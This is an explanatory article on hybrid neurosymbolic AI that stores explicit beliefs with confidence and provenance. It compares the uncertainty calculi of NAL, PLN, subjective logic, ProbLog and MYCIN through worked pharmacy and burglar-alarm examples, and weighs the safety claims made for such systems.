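# Hybrid symbolic and neural AI with explicit confidence and provenance: what it offers AI safety

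## What are explicit beliefs with confidence and provenance, and why might they matter for safety?

Most current AI systems, including large language models, store their information about the world in the weights of a neural network, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Symbolic AI, an older tradition, stores it as written statements that a program combines by rules. Some researchers want to join the two approaches. In their designs, neural networks handle perception and language, while the system records its beliefs as individual statements in a separate store. Each statement has a number for the amount of evidence behind it and a record of where it came from. These researchers expect such agents to be easier to understand, correct and control than agents whose knowledge is stored only in weights.

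A neurosymbolic, or hybrid, system combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Researchers define the category differently. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) defines the field by translation back and forth between a network and a symbolic description of it. Under this definition, reading and writing words is not enough for a language model to qualify, but an agent that also runs the code it writes does qualify. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) also includes language models that call outside programs and databases. By that standard, many ordinary AI agents are already hybrids. However, most of the safety argument concerns having a written record of the agent's beliefs, which is more specific than tool use.

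### How a symbolic system and a neural network store a belief

An explicit belief is a statement that a system stores separately from its other beliefs, so someone can read, edit or delete it individually. The belief store is the database or graph that holds these statements.

*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) gives an example in Narsese, the formal language of a reasoning program called NARS. The sentence "Jasiah values creativity" becomes `<Jasiah --> values_creativity>`. Two more statements record that Jasiah loves drawings and that anyone who loves drawings and values creativity is artistic. From these the program can conclude that Jasiah is artistic. No statement bears on whether Jasiah is not innovative, so the correct answer to that question is "Uncertain". Deleting the statement that Jasiah loves drawings removes the grounds for calling Jasiah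 artistic and leaves every other statement unchanged.

A neural network has no such line to delete. The *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) says language models store facts in a "distributed but partially localizable form", meaning that many weights contribute to one fact, though some layers matter more to it than others. Editing methods use this partial localization. ROME, for example, changes a single weight matrix in one chosen layer so that the model completes "Marie Curie discovered" with, say, krypton instead of radium. Such edits can disturb other facts about the same subject or fail to carry over to facts implied by the new one, and *ALOE* (2026) lists examples of both from earlier studies.

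An edited model may also still hold the original fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, edited thousands of facts in three language models with ROME and a related method, MEMIT. For each model and method, they then trained a single mask that switches off a small part of an edited layer. Switching off 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights restored the model's preference for the original answer in 68% to 82% of edits not used to train the mask. Holmov and colleagues conclude that these editing methods suppress a fact without erasing it. The largest of the three models had 7 billion parameters, and other editing methods may behave differently.

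A related problem is that training a model on new facts can leave it unable to use earlier ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a small model on twenty invented facts in sequence, such as a metal that melts when cooled. When each fact came as a bare repeated statement, the model afterwards answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With two dozen varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. Even when the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, a median of 69% of the rise in that statement's likelihood remained. The unmodified model answered 91% of questions correctly when the researchers put the fact into its prompt, though they graded those answers more leniently.

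Language models may still have beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred degrees of belief from models' outputs and used them to predict the models' answers to new prompts. They found this description useful for highly capable models. But an observer has to infer these beliefs from behavior, whereas an observer can look up the beliefs in a belief store.

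### What a bare probability leaves out

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an AI agent to judge whether a drug is safe for a certain type of patient. Source A reports 20 cases, 19 of them without harm, and Source B reports 5 cases, only 1 without harm. The agent stores the statement "this drug is safe for this type of patient" and needs to attach a number to it.

The frequency of a statement is the share of its evidence that is positive. Here that is the share of cases that went well, which is 0.95 by source A and 0.20 by source B. Frequency alone can mislead badly because it does not record how much evidence a source has. A third source with a single case, and no harm in it, would have a frequency of 1.00 and outrank source A. One more patient who came to harm would cut the third source's frequency to 0.50, but would lower source A's only from 0.95 to about 0.90.

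In NARS and similar systems, confidence is a second number, from 0 to 1, that measures how much evidence the frequency rests on. If a drug harmed half of a thousand patients, confidence is high because a thousand cases is a lot of evidence, even though nobody would call the drug safe. In ordinary speech, and in much writing on language models, "confidence" instead means the probability of being right. An uncertain logic is a formal language whose rules compute how well supported a conclusion is from how well supported its premises are. Each such logic has its own formula for confidence.

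Subjective logic, which is related to these systems, shows the difference clearly. The version in *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) splits every judgment into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *n* cases, the uncertainty is 2/(*n* + 2).

| Evidence | Cases | Without harm | Frequency | Uncertain part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
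| Source A | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Source B | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| A single good case | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

If the agent then needs a single number to act on, it adds half of the uncertain part to the belief. Source A comes out at 0.91 and the single good case at 0.67, so their order reverses. Standard probability theory can do this too if the agent stores more than a single probability. A statistician who keeps a whole distribution over the drug's rate of harm loses no information, and the subjective-logic judgment is mathematically equivalent to one such distribution.

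Even with two numbers, the pharmacist cannot tell whose cases these were. Provenance is the record of the sources and inference steps used to derive a belief. For the drug, it would list sources A and B and any rule that led from their reports to the verdict. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) proposes a shared format that attaches provenance and the calibration method to each probability, so that agents that have never interacted can compare their evidence when their probabilities disagree. Provenance can also govern how an agent speaks. In the design of *Truth for Believable AI* (2026), the agent never asserts a claim it inferred without qualification, however high its confidence, and never presents what a user has just told it as its own knowledge.

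### From expert systems to language-model agents

The need for such numbers became clear in the 1970s with MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on severe infections. It was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules collected from specialists. The specialists kept using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", as its developers recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, so the team attached a certainty factor to each conclusion. All but about 60 of some 500 rules eventually had one. A factor of 0.2 could mean that the evidence raised the probability by a fairly exact 20%, or that the rule's writer sensed a connection but was only 20% sure of it, and MYCIN had "no provision" for telling these apart. Some of the team preferred a single number, because a sounder method would have required doctors to estimate two or more quantities per rule. Certainty factors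 became the standard treatment of uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Certainty-Factor Model*. Bayesian networks, which link variables in a graph by conditional probabilities, later offered a more rigorous method, and the commentary *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999) calls MYCIN their forerunner. Pei Wang has been developing the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) since the 1990s. In *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, Wang (2025) assumes that a system never has enough knowledge or time, so its beliefs summarize its experience and stay open to revision. NARS uses Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), which gives each belief two numbers. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), developed by Ben Goertzel and colleagues, also uses two numbers but calls the frequency "strength". They used PLN in OpenCog, a project to build general AI around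 a shared graph of knowledge, and then in its successor, described in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023).

Meanwhile, deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, took over most of the field. The researcher digikar99 writes in *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning* that NARS "remained a niche", and d'Avila Garcez wrote in December 2025 that the industry's leaders had still not made neurosymbolic AI mainstream. But language models made it easier to turn ordinary text into formal statements. This used to require hand-built grammars, which took a lot of work to build and coped poorly with unrestricted language. Gabriel and Wang describe later systems that use a language model instead. Logic-LM passes the model's formal statements to a logic solver, and NARS-GPT couples a GPT-style model to NARS for lasting memory. In OmegaClaw, an agent built on Hyperon, a language model runs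 the agent itself and hands questions to a NAL engine or a PLN engine, with Hyperon's knowledge graph as part of its memory, according to the developer guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*. Anyone can inspect the control loop, which is about 200 lines of code, but the language model it calls is harder to inspect.

### The four safety claims

Advocates make four claims for systems of this kind, and the pharmacy agent can illustrate each.

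First, people can read the beliefs. A pharmacist who wonders why the agent approved the drug can open the store and find the statement, the 19 good cases out of 20, and the name of source A. Chiatti and colleagues contrast this with a neural network's internal representations, which reveal little when inspected directly. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) adds that a user can trace which symbols produced a result, and how.

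Because people can read explicit beliefs, they can also correct them. If source B turns out to have reported on the wrong patients, the pharmacist can delete its entry and the agent will continue reasoning without it. Marra and colleagues expect such corrections to improve the neural part as well, since developers can train it on them to keep the mistake from recurring.

Explicit beliefs can also limit what the agent does. The hospital might forbid the agent to release a drug unless both the frequency and the confidence of "this drug is safe" exceed set levels, and require it to call a pharmacist otherwise. Marra and colleagues discuss a general form of this called shielding, in which a separate layer checks each proposed action against a formal specification and blocks or repairs any that violate it. They point out that a shield enforces compliance, whereas rewards and penalties in training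 only encourage it.

The last and most ambitious claim is that explicit beliefs and rules can support guarantees. For example, engineers might prove that the agent never releases a drug while the store contains an unresolved report of serious harm. Marra and colleagues call this certification, and they say such guarantees are relative to a specification and depend on assumptions about perception and the environment.

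The advocates hope for different things. d'Avila Garcez presents neurosymbolic AI as a remedy for the unreliability of current models. In *DeAI After Mythos*, Goertzel promotes OmegaClaw, his own group's product, as a way to turn an uncertain report of a software flaw into an "auditable decision". digikar99 sees non-axiomatic reasoning as a "natural pathway to safe A(G)I", because a system that can measure how well founded its beliefs are can consult others when it is unsure.

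Participants in a 2023 discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, thought it unlikely that anyone could build a comparably capable system out of parts that are easy to read. Someone disagreed in a reply on LessWrong, its sister site, arguing that anyone who hopes to translate networks into a readable form must accept that such a form exists, and can then reasonably wish that AI had been built in it from the start. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned in 1976, in a paper that Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses in *Truly Part of You*, that a symbol named HAPPINESS may be nothing more than a suggestive English word. Among the advocates, Marra and colleagues note that a trace through the symbols does not explain how the neural network arrived at them, and Goertzel concedes that for complex software one can prove only limited properties of a defined core, under stated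 assumptions.

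## How does an uncertain logic compute confidence?

Suppose a hospital lets its agent release a drug only when frequency and confidence are above set levels. The hospital is relying on how the system computes those two numbers. The system uses reported cases where it has any, but for statements that nobody has tested directly, it has to compute the numbers from other statements in the store. NAL has the simplest formulas for both.

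### From evidence to frequency and confidence

Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, starts from amounts of evidence. If w is all the evidence that bears on a statement and w⁺ is the positive part of it, then

`f = w⁺/w` and `c = w/(w + k)`

where f is the frequency, c is the confidence and k is a positive constant, usually 1. Source A, with 19 good cases out of 20, gives a frequency of 0.95 and a confidence of 20/21, or 0.952. The single good case gives a frequency of 1.00 and a confidence of 0.5.

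Many other formulas would also rise from 0 towards 1 as evidence accumulates. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, chose this one because it gives the ratio of the evidence a system has now to the evidence it will have after k more units arrive. With k = 1, confidence is 0.999 after 999 cases, when one more case changes almost nothing, whereas after a single case the next one doubles the evidence. Confidence therefore measures how stable the frequency would be under new evidence. Wang denies that it is the probability that the frequency is correct, because NARS does not assume that a true long-run rate exists.

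The same two numbers also determine the range in which the frequency must lie after k more units of evidence. The lower bound is w⁺/(w + k), reached if all the new evidence is negative, and the upper bound is (w⁺ + k)/(w + k), reached if all of it is positive. The width of this range is always 1 − c. The range is 0.905 to 0.952 for source A and 0.5 to 1 for the single good case.

A frequency of 0 with confidence above 0 means that the evidence so far is against a statement, while a confidence of 0 means that there is no evidence. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) explains that NAL treats anything outside the system's memory as unknown, not as false. For example, an agent that has never come across a drug has no belief about whether it is safe.

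People can state an amount of evidence without literally counting cases. Xu compares the definition to a unit of measurement, which lets people state a length without laying the object next to the standard metre. This makes beliefs easy to enter by hand, but also easy to overstate. *DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) describes a current version of NARS that gives a statement entered without numbers a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9. With k = 1, that is as strong as nine good cases and no bad ones. A user's passing remark that a drug is safe, entered this way, would carry nearly twice the weight of source B's five cases.

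### A single number for decisions

To choose between options, NAL combines frequency and confidence into an expectation:

`e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5`

With no evidence, the expectation is 0.5, because the system has no reason to prefer a statement to its negation. As confidence approaches 1, the expectation approaches the frequency. Source A has an expectation of 0.929 and the single good case has 0.75, so source A ranks higher despite its lower frequency. Wang interprets the expectation as the odds at which the system should bet. The expectations of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, or someone could offer the system a set of bets it was certain to lose. In Brady's version of NARS, the agent carries out an action when the expectation exceeds a threshold that its operator can set.

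The choice of k affects these decisions. Temple University's *Inference Rules*, a page of lecture notes on NARS, has an exercise comparing two options. One has succeeded 19 times out of 20, like source A, and the other has succeeded n times out of n. The exercise is to find how large n must be for the perfect record to be the better bet. Setting the two expectations equal gives n = 18k/(k + 2). With k = 1, six perfect cases tie with source A and seven beat it. With k = 10, sixteen are needed to beat it. Wang calls k a "personality parameter", since a larger value makes a system more cautious, and does not think any one value is best.

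### Pooling two sources

When two sources report on the same statement, NAL's revision rule adds up their evidence. Sources A and B together have 20 good cases out of 25.

| Evidence | Good cases | Frequency | Confidence | Range after one more case | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.905–0.952 | 0.929 |
| Source B | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.833 | 0.167–0.333 | 0.250 |
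| A single good case | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500–1.000 | 0.750 |
| A and B pooled | 20 of 25 | 0.80 | 0.962 | 0.769–0.808 | 0.788 |

The pooled frequency is lower than source A's because it is an average of the two sources' frequencies, weighted by how many cases each has. The pooled confidence is higher than either source's because confidence depends only on the amount of evidence, and 25 cases are more than 20, whether or not the extra five support the claim. If the hospital required at least 0.9 for both numbers, the agent could release the drug on source A's report alone, but not after adding source B's, because the pooled frequency is below 0.9.

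The pooled frequency of 0.80 also falls well outside source A's range, because that range covers only the next k units of evidence (here, one case) and source B added five.

A system that stores only frequencies and confidences can still pool them, because it can recover the amount of evidence from c/(1 − c) = w/k. Written out, the revision rule is

`f = [f₁c₁(1 − c₂) + f₂c₂(1 − c₁)] / [c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁)]`

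and the new confidence is the denominator of that fraction divided by itself plus (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂). Putting in sources A and B gives 0.80 and 0.962 again. A single source with 20 good cases out of 25 would produce the same pair, so the two numbers do not reveal that the sources disagreed sharply.

Revision makes sense only if the two reports share no cases. When NARS detects shared evidence, it keeps the belief with the higher confidence instead of combining them.

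### Chains of deduction

Most of what an agent needs to know will not be in any report, and it has to infer it. The basic rule of deduction goes from "S is a kind of M" and "M is a kind of P" to "S is a kind of P". Wang's specification gives the conclusion

`f = f₁f₂` and `c = f₁f₂c₁c₂`

and Xu confirms that this is still the standard function. In Brady's example, the system knows that robins are birds and that birds are animals, each with a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9. It concludes that robins are animals, with a confidence of 0.81.

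The frequencies enter into the confidence because a false premise makes the deduction uninformative. Suppose the agent is sure that a drug is not a penicillin and that penicillins are safe for a certain patient. Nothing follows about whether the drug is safe for that patient, and the formula gives a confidence of 0. Wang's 2001 paper used an older function, f = f₁f₂/(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂) and c = c₁c₂(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂). With that function, the agent would conclude from the same two premises, with full confidence, that the drug is unsafe.

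Confidence shrinks with each link added to a chain. The table shows how it shrinks when every link has a confidence of 0.9 and the system joins the links one after another.

| Links in the chain | Every link has frequency 1.0 | Every link has frequency 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0.90) | (0.90, 0.90) |
| 2 | (1.00, 0.81) | (0.81, 0.66) |
| 3 | (1.00, 0.73) | (0.73, 0.43) |
| 4 | (1.00, 0.66) | (0.66, 0.25) |
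| 5 | (1.00, 0.59) | (0.59, 0.14) |

A conclusion drawn through five links that each hold nine times out of ten has a confidence of 0.14, equivalent to less than a fifth of one case of evidence. Its expectation is 0.51, barely above chance. Although each link looks strong, any sensible threshold would stop an agent from acting on the conclusion.

The confidence also depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If the system joins the four links with frequency 0.9 in pairs and then joins the two results, the confidence is 0.28 instead of 0.25. Similarly, *Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables* (2018) reports that combining judgments with subjective logic's standard operators gives an uncertainty that depends on their order.

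### Induction and abduction

Induction generalizes from an instance. If amoxicillin is safe for a patient and amoxicillin is a penicillin, perhaps penicillins are safe for that patient. Abduction infers a possible cause from an effect. If people allergic to a drug get a rash, and this patient has a rash, perhaps the patient is allergic to the drug. Both arguments are invalid in classical logic, since another penicillin could be harmful and measles could have caused the rash.

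NAL accepts both but caps their confidence. In either case the term that the premises share (amoxicillin, or the rash) counts as at most one piece of evidence for the conclusion. In induction, if "M is P" has truth value (f₁, c₁) and "M is S" has (f₂, c₂), then "S is P" gets

`f = f₁` and `c = f₂c₁c₂/(f₂c₁c₂ + k)`

Abduction works the same way as induction, with the roles of the two premises swapped. With k = 1, neither induction nor abduction can produce a confidence above 0.5, even from completely certain premises. If both premises have a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9, deduction gives a confidence of 0.81, while induction and abduction give 0.45. An inductive or abductive conclusion can still have a frequency of 1.0, because all the evidence so far supports it.

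Evidence from more drugs makes up for this weakness. Ten different penicillins, each with separate evidence of the same quality, would together supply 8.1 units of evidence. Revision would then raise the confidence that penicillins are safe for this patient to 0.89.

The rules also work together when beliefs conflict. *Inference Rules* has an example with bare letters, which translates easily into pharmacy terms. The system starts with three statements:

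- the drug is a penicillin (1.00, 0.60)
- penicillins are safe for this patient (1.00, 0.30)
- the drug is safe for this patient (0.00, 0.80)

These beliefs cannot all be right. If the drug is a penicillin and penicillins are safe, then the drug should be safe, but there is evidence that it is not. Abduction combines that evidence with the belief that penicillins are safe, and produces a little evidence that the drug is not a penicillin. Revision adds this to the existing belief that the drug is a penicillin, which moves to (0.86, 0.64). Induction combines the evidence that the drug is unsafe with the belief that it is a penicillin, and produces evidence that penicillins are not safe. The belief that they are safe drops to (0.47, 0.48). Deduction slightly raises the belief that the drug is safe, to (0.05, 0.81). The belief with the least evidence changes most, and the system needs no special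 procedure for deciding which belief to revise.

### PLN and the probability of terms

PLN uses the same kinds of inference but bases them on probability theory. A deduction in NAL needs truth values only for its two premises. PLN also needs a probability for each term, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen thing in the current context is an instance of it. Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, give this formula for the strength of a deduction from "A is B" and "B is C":

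`s_AC = s_AB·s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B·s_BC)/(1 − s_B)`

Here s_AB is the probability that an A is a B, and s_B is the probability of B itself. Suppose A is the set of patients on a ward, B is the set of patients with a certain gene variant, and C is the set of patients who respond to a drug. Among all patients, 30% have the variant and 40% respond. Of those with the variant, 80% respond. On the ward, 90% have the variant. What share of the ward's patients will respond?

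Out of 100 patients on the ward, 90 have the variant, and 80% of those, or 72, should respond. NAL uses only this first part of the formula, so its frequency is 0.72. PLN also includes the other 10 patients. In the population, 400 of 1,000 people respond, and 240 of those 400 have the variant. That leaves 160 who respond among the 700 without it, or about 23%. At that rate, about 2.3 of the 10 remaining patients should respond, so PLN's strength is about 0.743.

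PLN and NAL differ more when few members of A belong to B. If only 10% of the ward had the variant, PLN would use background statistics to estimate that 29% of the patients respond, and most of the responders would lack the variant. NAL would give a frequency of 0.08 with a confidence of at most 0.08, which means it would treat the question as almost completely open.

PLN's estimate assumes independence. The formula assumes that patients with the variant respond at the same rate on ward A as elsewhere, and that the same is true of patients without it. If the ward's patients were unusually old and age affected the response, the estimate would be off. Goertzel and colleagues show how far off it can be in the worst case. If half of A is in B and half of B is in C, then A and C could be the same set or have no members in common, so the true proportion of A in C could be 1 or 0.

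The book also derives the formula by averaging s_AC over every possible choice of sets A, B and C that fits the given probabilities. This derivation doesn't assume independence at the outset, but it does assume that all of those choices are equally likely. Goertzel and colleagues acknowledge that an unknown dependency will make the results inaccurate, and they call this "an unavoidable problem". They offer another formula, s_AB·s_BC/min(1, s_AB + s_BC), based on the idea that the members of a concept cluster together. For ward A it gives 0.72, the same as NAL.

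The probabilities also have to be consistent. If 30% of all patients have the variant and 90% of patients in ward A do, then ward A cannot contain more than a third of all patients. NAL doesn't require this consistency. Wang describes each NAL statement as based on its own body of evidence, without a single probability distribution that covers all the statements.

For induction and abduction, PLN first uses Bayes' rule to reverse a premise and then applies deduction. Suppose 60% of patients with the variant are on ward A, and the ward holds 20% of all patients. Bayes' rule gives 0.6 × 0.3/0.2 = 0.9 for the share of the ward's patients with the variant, and deduction again gives 0.743. NAL's induction would take its frequency, 0.8, directly from the patients with the variant. If both premises had a confidence of 0.9, the conclusion would have a confidence of only 0.33.

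PLN has more than one way of expressing confidence. The fullest in the book is the indefinite probability, which consists of an interval [L, U] and two further numbers, b and k. The system assigns a probability of b to its estimate lying between L and U after k more observations. This approach adapts the work of the statistician Peter Walley, whose intervals follow the same formula as NAL's range for the near future. Plain intervals tend to widen towards [0, 1] as a system chains inferences, because they cover the worst case at each step. Accepting a b below 1 keeps the intervals narrow enough to use.

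### When NAL and PLN agree

If B and C are both rare, the second part of PLN's deduction formula is nearly zero, leaving s_AB·s_BC, NAL's current formula for frequency. In *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, Goertzel (2024) considered a different case, in which the system knows very little about the term probabilities. He argued that the second part then carries so little weight that one can drop it. He compared the two systems on the product of strength (or frequency) and confidence, which he calls power.

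In one example of deduction, the premises have strengths of 0.6 and 0.7 and confidences of 0.8 and 0.9. PLN gives a strength of 0.42 and a confidence of 0.72, while NARS gives a frequency of 0.477 and a confidence of 0.634. Multiplying strength or frequency by confidence gives 0.3024 in both systems, and the algebra shows that the two products are always equal for deduction. For induction, the products are 0.3024 in PLN and 0.3014 in NARS, and for abduction they are 0.084 and 0.118.

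The agreement is more fragile than these figures suggest. Goertzel used the older NARS deduction function from Wang's 2001 paper. The current function gives a frequency of 0.42, which matches PLN's strength exactly, and a confidence of 0.302, but the product of frequency and confidence drops to 0.127. The close match for induction depends on setting k to 0.5. With the usual k = 1, the NARS product is about 0.20. Goertzel says that the two systems give "extremely different" results once the term probabilities are reasonably well known, above all for induction and abduction, where PLN relies on Bayes' rule. A developer who replaced one logic with the other therefore could not keep the same safety thresholds.

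### Subjective logic and base rates

Besides belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), subjective logic has a fourth number, the base rate (a). With r good cases and s bad ones, Jøsang, in *Belief Calculus*, defines the first three as

`b = r/(r + s + 2)`, `d = s/(r + s + 2)` and `u = 2/(r + s + 2)`

The base rate, a, is the probability one would give the statement before seeing any evidence. The expected probability is b + a·u. The pharmacy agent added half of the uncertain part to the belief, so it used a base rate of 0.5.

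Jøsang uses the example of an urn with red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws eight balls, and seven are red. With a base rate of 0.5, the judgment that the next ball will be red has a belief of 0.7, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.2, so the expected probability is 0.8. If belief and disbelief add up to 1, no uncertainty remains and the judgment is an ordinary probability (*Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs*, 2007). If both are 0, there is no evidence.

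Every such judgment with some uncertainty left corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each rate between 0 and 1 is. The curve has two parameters, α = r + 2a and β = s + 2(1 − a), and its average is α/(α + β). For the urn, α is 8 and β is 2, so the average is again 0.8. The curve narrows as the number of cases grows. For questions with more than two possible answers, *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) uses the Dirichlet distribution, a generalization of the Beta distribution.

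The 2 in these formulas is a convention. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators* (2018) replaces it with a general constant W, which makes the similarity to NAL clear. If W equals k and the base rate is 0.5, subjective logic's uncertainty equals 1 − c and its expected probability equals NAL's expectation. With k = 2, NAL would give the same values as subjective logic, 0.91 for source A and 0.67 for the single good case. The numbers mean different things in the two logics, because a Beta distribution describes an unknown but fixed rate, and Wang does not assume that such a rate exists.

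Unlike NAL's expectation, subjective logic's includes a base rate, which represents background knowledge. Suppose only one in ten drugs of a certain type is safe for these patients. With a base rate of 0.1, the expected probability for the single good case falls from 0.67 to 0.40, while source A's falls only from 0.91 to 0.87. The more evidence there is, the less the base rate matters. But someone has to supply the base rate, and a bad one distorts the result most when evidence is scarce.

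### ProbLog and possible worlds

ProbLog, a programming language for probabilistic logic, instead attaches probabilities to basic facts and leaves the rules certain. *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a burglar alarm. The probability of a burglary is 0.1 and that of an earthquake is 0.2. John and Mary each have a 0.7 probability of hearing the alarm if it goes off. Under the rules, either a burglary or an earthquake sets off the alarm, and anyone who hears it calls.

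Each of the four uncertain facts can be true or false, which makes 16 possible worlds. ProbLog treats the facts as independent, so the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its facts. The world where all four facts are true has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0098. To find the probability that John calls, ProbLog adds up the probabilities of the six worlds in which he does, which gives 0.196. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) describes this as the probability that the statement can be proved in a randomly drawn world.

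Adding up worlds handles shared causes correctly. The worlds in which John and Mary both call have a total probability of 0.137. Multiplying the separate probabilities of the two calls would give only 0.038, because it ignores that the same alarm prompts both. Adding up worlds also handles competing explanations. If John calls, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1 to 0.36. If we then add the fact that there was an earthquake, the probability drops back to 0.1, since the earthquake already accounts for the call. Rules in NAL and PLN work on a few statements at a time, so they need other ways to avoid double counting. NAL, for instance, does not combine premises when it detects that they share evidence.

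The number of worlds doubles with every uncertain fact, so 30 facts produce more than a billion. Fierens and colleagues avoid listing them all by translating the program into a weighted logical formula, which existing solvers can evaluate much more efficiently.

ProbLog also assumes that anything its facts and rules do not imply is false. In a pharmacy program, a drug with no recorded path to harm would count as harmless, whereas NAL would assign a confidence of 0 and leave the question open. A ProbLog probability does not show how much evidence supports it, so a fact marked 0.95 could come from 20 cases or 20,000.

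Several researchers have tried to repair this. *Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables* replaces ProbLog's fixed probabilities with Beta distributions, adding the second number from subjective logic. Azzolini, Riguzzi and Swift (2025), in *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs*, use intervals. In their example, 30% of the balls in an urn are red, 10% are blue, and the rest are either blue or yellow, so the share of blue balls could be anything from 10% to 70%. Their programs carry both limits through the reasoning, so nobody has to choose a single figure without evidence. They have in mind systems such as a drone whose image classifier can identify an object as a passenger vehicle but not always which kind.

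Whoever fills the belief store has to supply different things for each of these systems, and "confidence" means something different in each.

| System | Main number | Measure of how much is known | What it needs or assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAL | Frequency: the share of evidence that is positive | Confidence, w/(w + k) | A value for k; premises that do not share evidence |
| PLN | Strength: an estimated probability | Confidence, or an interval with a probability that later estimates will fall inside it | Consistent probabilities for all terms; independence, or another assumption about how concepts overlap |
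| Subjective logic | Expected probability, b + a·u | Uncertainty, 2/(r + s + 2) | A base rate; a fixed underlying rate, if one reads the judgment as a Beta distribution |
| ProbLog | Probability: the total for all worlds in which the statement is true | None in the basic version | Exact probabilities for independent facts; rules complete enough that whatever they do not imply is false |

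## Can the confidence values be trusted?

An uncertain logic has fixed formulas, so anyone can check whether a system applied them correctly. But the result can still be wrong if an input is wrong, as when someone enters a rumor with a confidence of 0.9. It can also be wrong when every input is accurate, because a formula may assume that two reports are independent when one is a copy of the other. Much of the criticism of uncertain logics, starting with criticism of MYCIN, concerns such hidden assumptions.

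### What certainty factors assumed

The encyclopedia entry *The Certainty-Factor Model* explains MYCIN's arithmetic with an example. Holmes's neighbor Watson, a practical joker, calls to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. A more reliable neighbor, Mrs. Gibbons, also reports the alarm. Watson's call supports "the alarm is ringing" with a certainty factor of 0.5, and Gibbons's call with 0.9. MYCIN combines two supporting factors x and y as x + y − xy, which gives 0.95. It then multiplies this by 0.99, the factor for the rule from alarm to burglary, so the two calls support "there is a burglary" with a factor of 0.94.

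A certainty factor measures a change in belief. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1986) relates these factors to probability through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. MYCIN's formula for combining support matches Bayes' rule exactly if a factor equals 1 − 1/λ, where λ is the likelihood ratio. Watson's 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 2 and Gibbons's 0.9 to a ratio of 10. Multiplying the ratios gives 20, which corresponds to a factor of 1 − 1/20, or 0.95, the same result as MYCIN's formula.

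Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two calls are independent, both when the alarm is ringing and when it is not. If Gibbons called only because Watson had told her about the alarm, her call would add almost no evidence, but MYCIN would still count it in full. An earlier critique, *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), found that much of the model was equivalent to probability theory with independence assumed.

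This condition is very hard to meet in medicine. Suppose a patient has meningitis or one of two other diseases, and the symptoms are independent of each other within each disease. If the patient doesn't have meningitis, the symptoms usually do depend on each other, because each symptom is a clue to which of the other two diseases the patient has. Heckerman concluded that the model's assumptions rarely hold in practice.

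People can also misread the numbers. The entry gives a full set of probabilities for the Holmes story, including a 0.01% chance of a burglary before anyone calls. With those figures, the two calls raise the probability of a burglary about sixteenfold, to 0.16%. The factor of 0.94 describes that increase, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a burglary is almost certain.

MYCIN's original definition of a certainty factor also made the result depend on the order of the evidence. Under that definition, a factor of 0.7 moves the current probability 70% of the way to 1, and a factor of −0.5 moves it halfway to 0. Heckerman applied both factors to a probability of 0.4. The result is 0.41 if the favorable evidence comes first and 0.76 if it comes second. An agent that followed this definition could release or withhold a drug depending on which report it read first. MYCIN's combination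 formulas gave the same result in either order, so they did not match the definition.

### Rules and possible worlds

Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can set off his alarm, and he hears on the radio that there has been one. This makes the alarm more credible but, as in the ProbLog example, a burglary less likely. With the entry's probabilities, the chance of a burglary falls from 0.16% to 0.06%. MYCIN's rules instead raise the certainty factor for a burglary from 0.94 to 0.99, because the newscast supports an earthquake, an earthquake supports the alarm, and the alarm supports a burglary.

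Adding a rule that an earthquake is evidence against a burglary would not solve the problem. If neither neighbor had called, news of an earthquake should not change Holmes's confidence that there was a burglary, but the rule would lower it. To get every case right, the system would need a separate rule for each combination of observations.

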